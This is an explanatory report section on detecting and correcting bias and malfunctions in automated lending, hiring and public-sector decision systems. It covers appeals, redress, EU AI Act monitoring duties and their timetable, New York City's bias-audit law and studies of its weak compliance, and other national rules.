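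Suppose a broken income feed causes 80 wrong refusals a month and 5% of those applicants appeal. The lender would receive four appeals, which could easily look like unrelated mistakes. Staff would see the connection only if they linked each successful appeal to the decision log, where all four applications show an income of zero.

Appeals are more useful for correcting individual errors than for finding a learned bias. A loan applicant can point out that the lender has the wrong figure for her income, but she can't see that it refuses people like her more often. The lender can compare how often appeals succeed in each group, but the result is ambiguous. If 40% of appeals from group B succeed and 20% from group A, the model may be making more mistakes about group B, or perhaps only the strongest applicants in group B appeal.

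Many people don't know that a system has assessed them. Someone the police software wrongly returns as a possible match may never hear about it. A separate system of live cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson in London. He found out because police detained him for 30 minutes, and he took legal action.

Representatives can object on behalf of people who don't know enough to complain. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates while developing Smart Check. After the council objected, the city removed variables such as age from the model. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the council also asked the city to stop the project, but the city went ahead.

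### Putting past decisions right

Repairing a model does not help the people it has already refused. If a broken data feed caused the bias, the lender can correct the incomes in its log, rerun the applications, and offer loans to the applicants who now pass. It can also consider compensating anyone who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

After a learned bias there may be no such list. To give good applicants in both groups the same chance of approval, the lender would have had to approve 240 more people in group B, of whom 72 would have repaid, but it can't tell which 72. Its best option is probably to invite all 1,160 refused applicants to apply again under the repaired model. The Justice Department's summary of the Meta case likewise mentions a civil penalty but no payments to users who missed housing adverts, and those users would be hard to identify.

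The UK government has asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the face-matching bias affected anyone, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The inspectors' success will depend on whether forces kept records of each search and of what officers did with the result.

Redress gets more expensive the longer a fault lasts. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. *Voortgangsrapportage* (2025), a Dutch report on discrimination in public services, notes that redress schemes cost billions. For the lender with the broken feed, every month of delay adds 80 files to reopen, and more of the people in them will have moved, borrowed elsewhere or given up.

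## What the law requires and how far it is followed

Few laws set a deadline for a lender to discover a broken data feed or a learned bias. The European Union has written the most detailed monitoring duties, but it has postponed most of them until December 2027. New York City has enforced a yearly bias audit requirement for hiring tools since 2023, but few employers have published an audit.

### Which EU duties apply now

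The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer, so a lender that builds and uses its own model is both.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The table gives the dates for stand-alone systems such as credit models. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

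| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Providers and deployers | May use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | July 2026 |
| 10 | Provider | Check training data for bias, gaps and errors | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | Let people oversee, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 15 | Provider | Limit feedback loops | 2 December 2027 |
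| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor use, keep logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data after release | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The last two dates are misleading, because providers probably have little to do under Articles 72 and 73 yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and the amendment doesn't postpone either article. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027.

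The Act will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore launch a model in November 2027 and stay outside the rules until it significantly redesigned the model. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

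### What the duties would change for a lender

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't set a limit on disparity or specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use.

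The logging rules would leave gaps in the lender's monitoring. Article 12 requires a system to record events throughout its life, but it doesn't require a record of each applicant's group or whether the loan was repaid. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the inputs and score for a borrower who defaults in month 20.

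Article 15 deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. A model that stays fixed between quarterly retrainings may not count as such a system. However, Article 10 requires providers to look for bias where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, which describes the lender's retraining data well.

Deployers must monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks, however, can meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance, which don't necessarily require anyone to compare selection rates.

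Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan but doesn't specify which measures to use or how often to apply them. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin, to publish guidance and a template. Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. But a disparity alone doesn't prove a breach, so a provider may not know when the 15-day reporting period has started.

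### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU law generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, health or religion. Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces a rule in Article 10 that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and extends the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems. It permits them to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

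The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, and the final text uses that standard.

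Two of these conditions could obstruct monitoring. One bars the organisation from sending the data to other parties or letting them access it. This could prevent an outside auditor from seeing individual records, and could rule out some of the schemes in which an employer and a trusted third party each hold half of an encrypted answer. The other requires the data to be deleted, so a lender that has deleted its group data after correcting a gap between groups can't use it to check whether the gap has returned. The lender could keep each group's totals, but those wouldn't let it trace a new gap to individual cases.

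### The draft standard on bias

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a version dated November 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on logging and human oversight as unfinished too, while the standard on quality management is complete.

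The draft covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording could let companies decide which disparities to treat as a problem, although they would still have to obey discrimination law. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the standards bodies' role, quotes the Commission's instruction that the standards should minimise risks to fundamental rights.

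To save time, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a favourable public consultation. They would then address comments from the consultation in the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18283, companies could rely on the first version before anyone has dealt with objections to it.

### The puzzle of Article 14

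Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly names a cognitive bias. The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the likely causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence and support.

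A breach would be hard to prove. If a loan officer follows a wrong recommendation, she may have trusted the system too much or made a reasonable mistake, and an investigator can seldom tell which from a single decision. The investigator would need many decisions and would have to know what an unbiased officer would have done in each.

People may disagree about whether an AI system's selection was fair, and so about whether its overseer relied on it too much. Suppose a provider says that its hiring system should select women at no less than 80% of the men's rate, and the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An overseer who accepts this result has broken the provider's rule, but she may have judged sensibly, because one more woman would have closed the gap. She must also consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. The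 provider, the employer and a court could each reach a different conclusion.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at working conditions or at time stamps that show how long each decision took. They also warn that providers could avoid blame by encouraging overseers to override too often, since the Act mentions only over-reliance.

The puzzle is less serious for malfunctions, because a lender can plant errors and see whether its officers catch them. It could also measure how strongly the recommendation influences officers by hiding it from a random half of them and comparing the two groups' decisions. Judging whether that influence is excessive would still require knowing which decisions were right.

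Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, find that the Act mentions fairness five times in 144 pages and never defines it in the binding text. They conclude that the Act only partly supports using human oversight to achieve fairness.

### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires the automated decision or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

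A company can't always avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. In the 2023 Schufa case, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the court linked human intervention to fairness in this case. But Article 22 helps only people who know they can object.

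### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but each day of use can count as a separate violation.

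The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The law requires publication of these ratios but sets no minimum. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and they may pool data from several employers. Pooling can hide large gaps at individual positions, as the pymetrics study showed.

For a tool that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cutoff. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and group B's average score is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If scores follow a normal curve, about 550 people in group A and 450 in group B are above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 10%, it will interview 122 people from group A and 78 from group B, a ratio of 0.64.

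### State and federal rules

Other US rules mostly encourage monitoring without fixing a schedule. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. It requires employers to notify workers but not to carry out an audit. Under an older Illinois law, employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person must report figures on race and ethnicity each year. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. A court there can consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to do so.

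An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. Agencies must test the system, review it periodically and look for harmful effects, including violations of civil-rights law. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though officials can grant waivers. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced included a separate duty to monitor for discrimination against protected groups.

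Another order from April 2025 reduces the pressure on private companies by telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended that. Impact ratios are evidence of such a disadvantage. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and the order can't repeal a statute. In lending, the doctrine has rested more on agency rules and court decisions, which makes it easier to weaken.

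### Australia's technical standard

The Australian government's technical standard for AI treats monitoring as a stage in a system's life, not a yearly event. *Monitor*, the Digital Transformation Agency's section on this stage, calls for continuous performance evaluation, detection of anomalies, intervention and a planned response to incidents. It calls for these because changes in the inputs or the operating environment can degrade a system after release. An agency that followed it would look for malfunctions such as the lender's broken feed, which New York's audit might miss. But outsiders would find a continuous duty inside an agency harder to check than an audit with a publication date.

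### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and found reports from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters don't use a score in any of these ways can choose not to publish an audit, and an outsider can't tell whether that decision was right. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

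A longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits and covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, while others may have missed the deadline. Some of the 2024 reports also seemed to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports.

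The quality of the audits varied widely. Most used records of real applicants, but 16% of the reports used test data. In one of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results couldn't reveal anything about the tool. Employers sometimes replaced the previous audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it difficult to track a gap between groups over time.

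Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 known applicants from a group, or 45%, and the highest rate for any group is 50%, so the published ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio could be as low as 0.60. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed they were distributed like the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

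### How the city enforced its law

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that itself conducts these bias audits. The review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

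These are possible violations, and one company may account for several. But both sides examined the same companies, so the difference suggests that the city's method missed problems that another reviewer could see. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, as state auditors noted in a separate review (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). A city spokesperson said the latest annual report documented a record number of tools.

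### Published audits in the Global South

Published audits are even rarer where no law requires an audit. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. These two figures can't be used to calculate an audit rate, because they cover different regions and nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are in use.

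The count also leaves out unpublished audits. One examined a national system that scores 3.9 million children for risk of harm, using 280 pieces of information about each. The auditors found that in practice the system detected poverty, and that it often scored children unlike any in its training data. Their report, delivered in March 2020, was never published, and the 2026 paper describes it without naming the country. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International couldn't complete an audit of a welfare system because it was refused access.

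Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is money. They want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They have an interest in this recommendation, since their organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits and did much of the work they counted. But their evidence suggests that paying for an audit isn't enough unless the contract also requires publication.

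### Should audits have a fixed date?

The best argument for a fixed deadline is that outsiders can see when a company has missed it. A duty to monitor "as appropriate" lets a company check rarely, or stop once the figures are good. Yearly audits also let the public compare employers, if the audits use the same measures and old reports stay online. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a version number for every tool, which would make missed deadlines and changes to tools easier to spot.

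The argument against relying on yearly audits is that a fault starting at a random point in the year lasts six months on average before the next audit. If a broken data feed causes 80 wrong refusals a month, about 480 people are wrongly refused in that time, compared with 40 if the lender checks monthly and catches the fault at the first check.

A yearly average can also hide a fault that someone has already fixed. Suppose the feed breaks for one month and group B's selection rate drops from 42% to 38%. The impact ratio is 0.76 for that month but 0.83 for the whole year, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The published figures also go out of date if a provider replaces a rented model.

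A fixed audit date therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as the only one. A law could require a published audit every year, with monthly figures, and another audit whenever the model, its target or its threshold changes. Employers with few applicants would need different rules, because their monthly figures would mostly reflect chance, and even a year of data might be too little to test.
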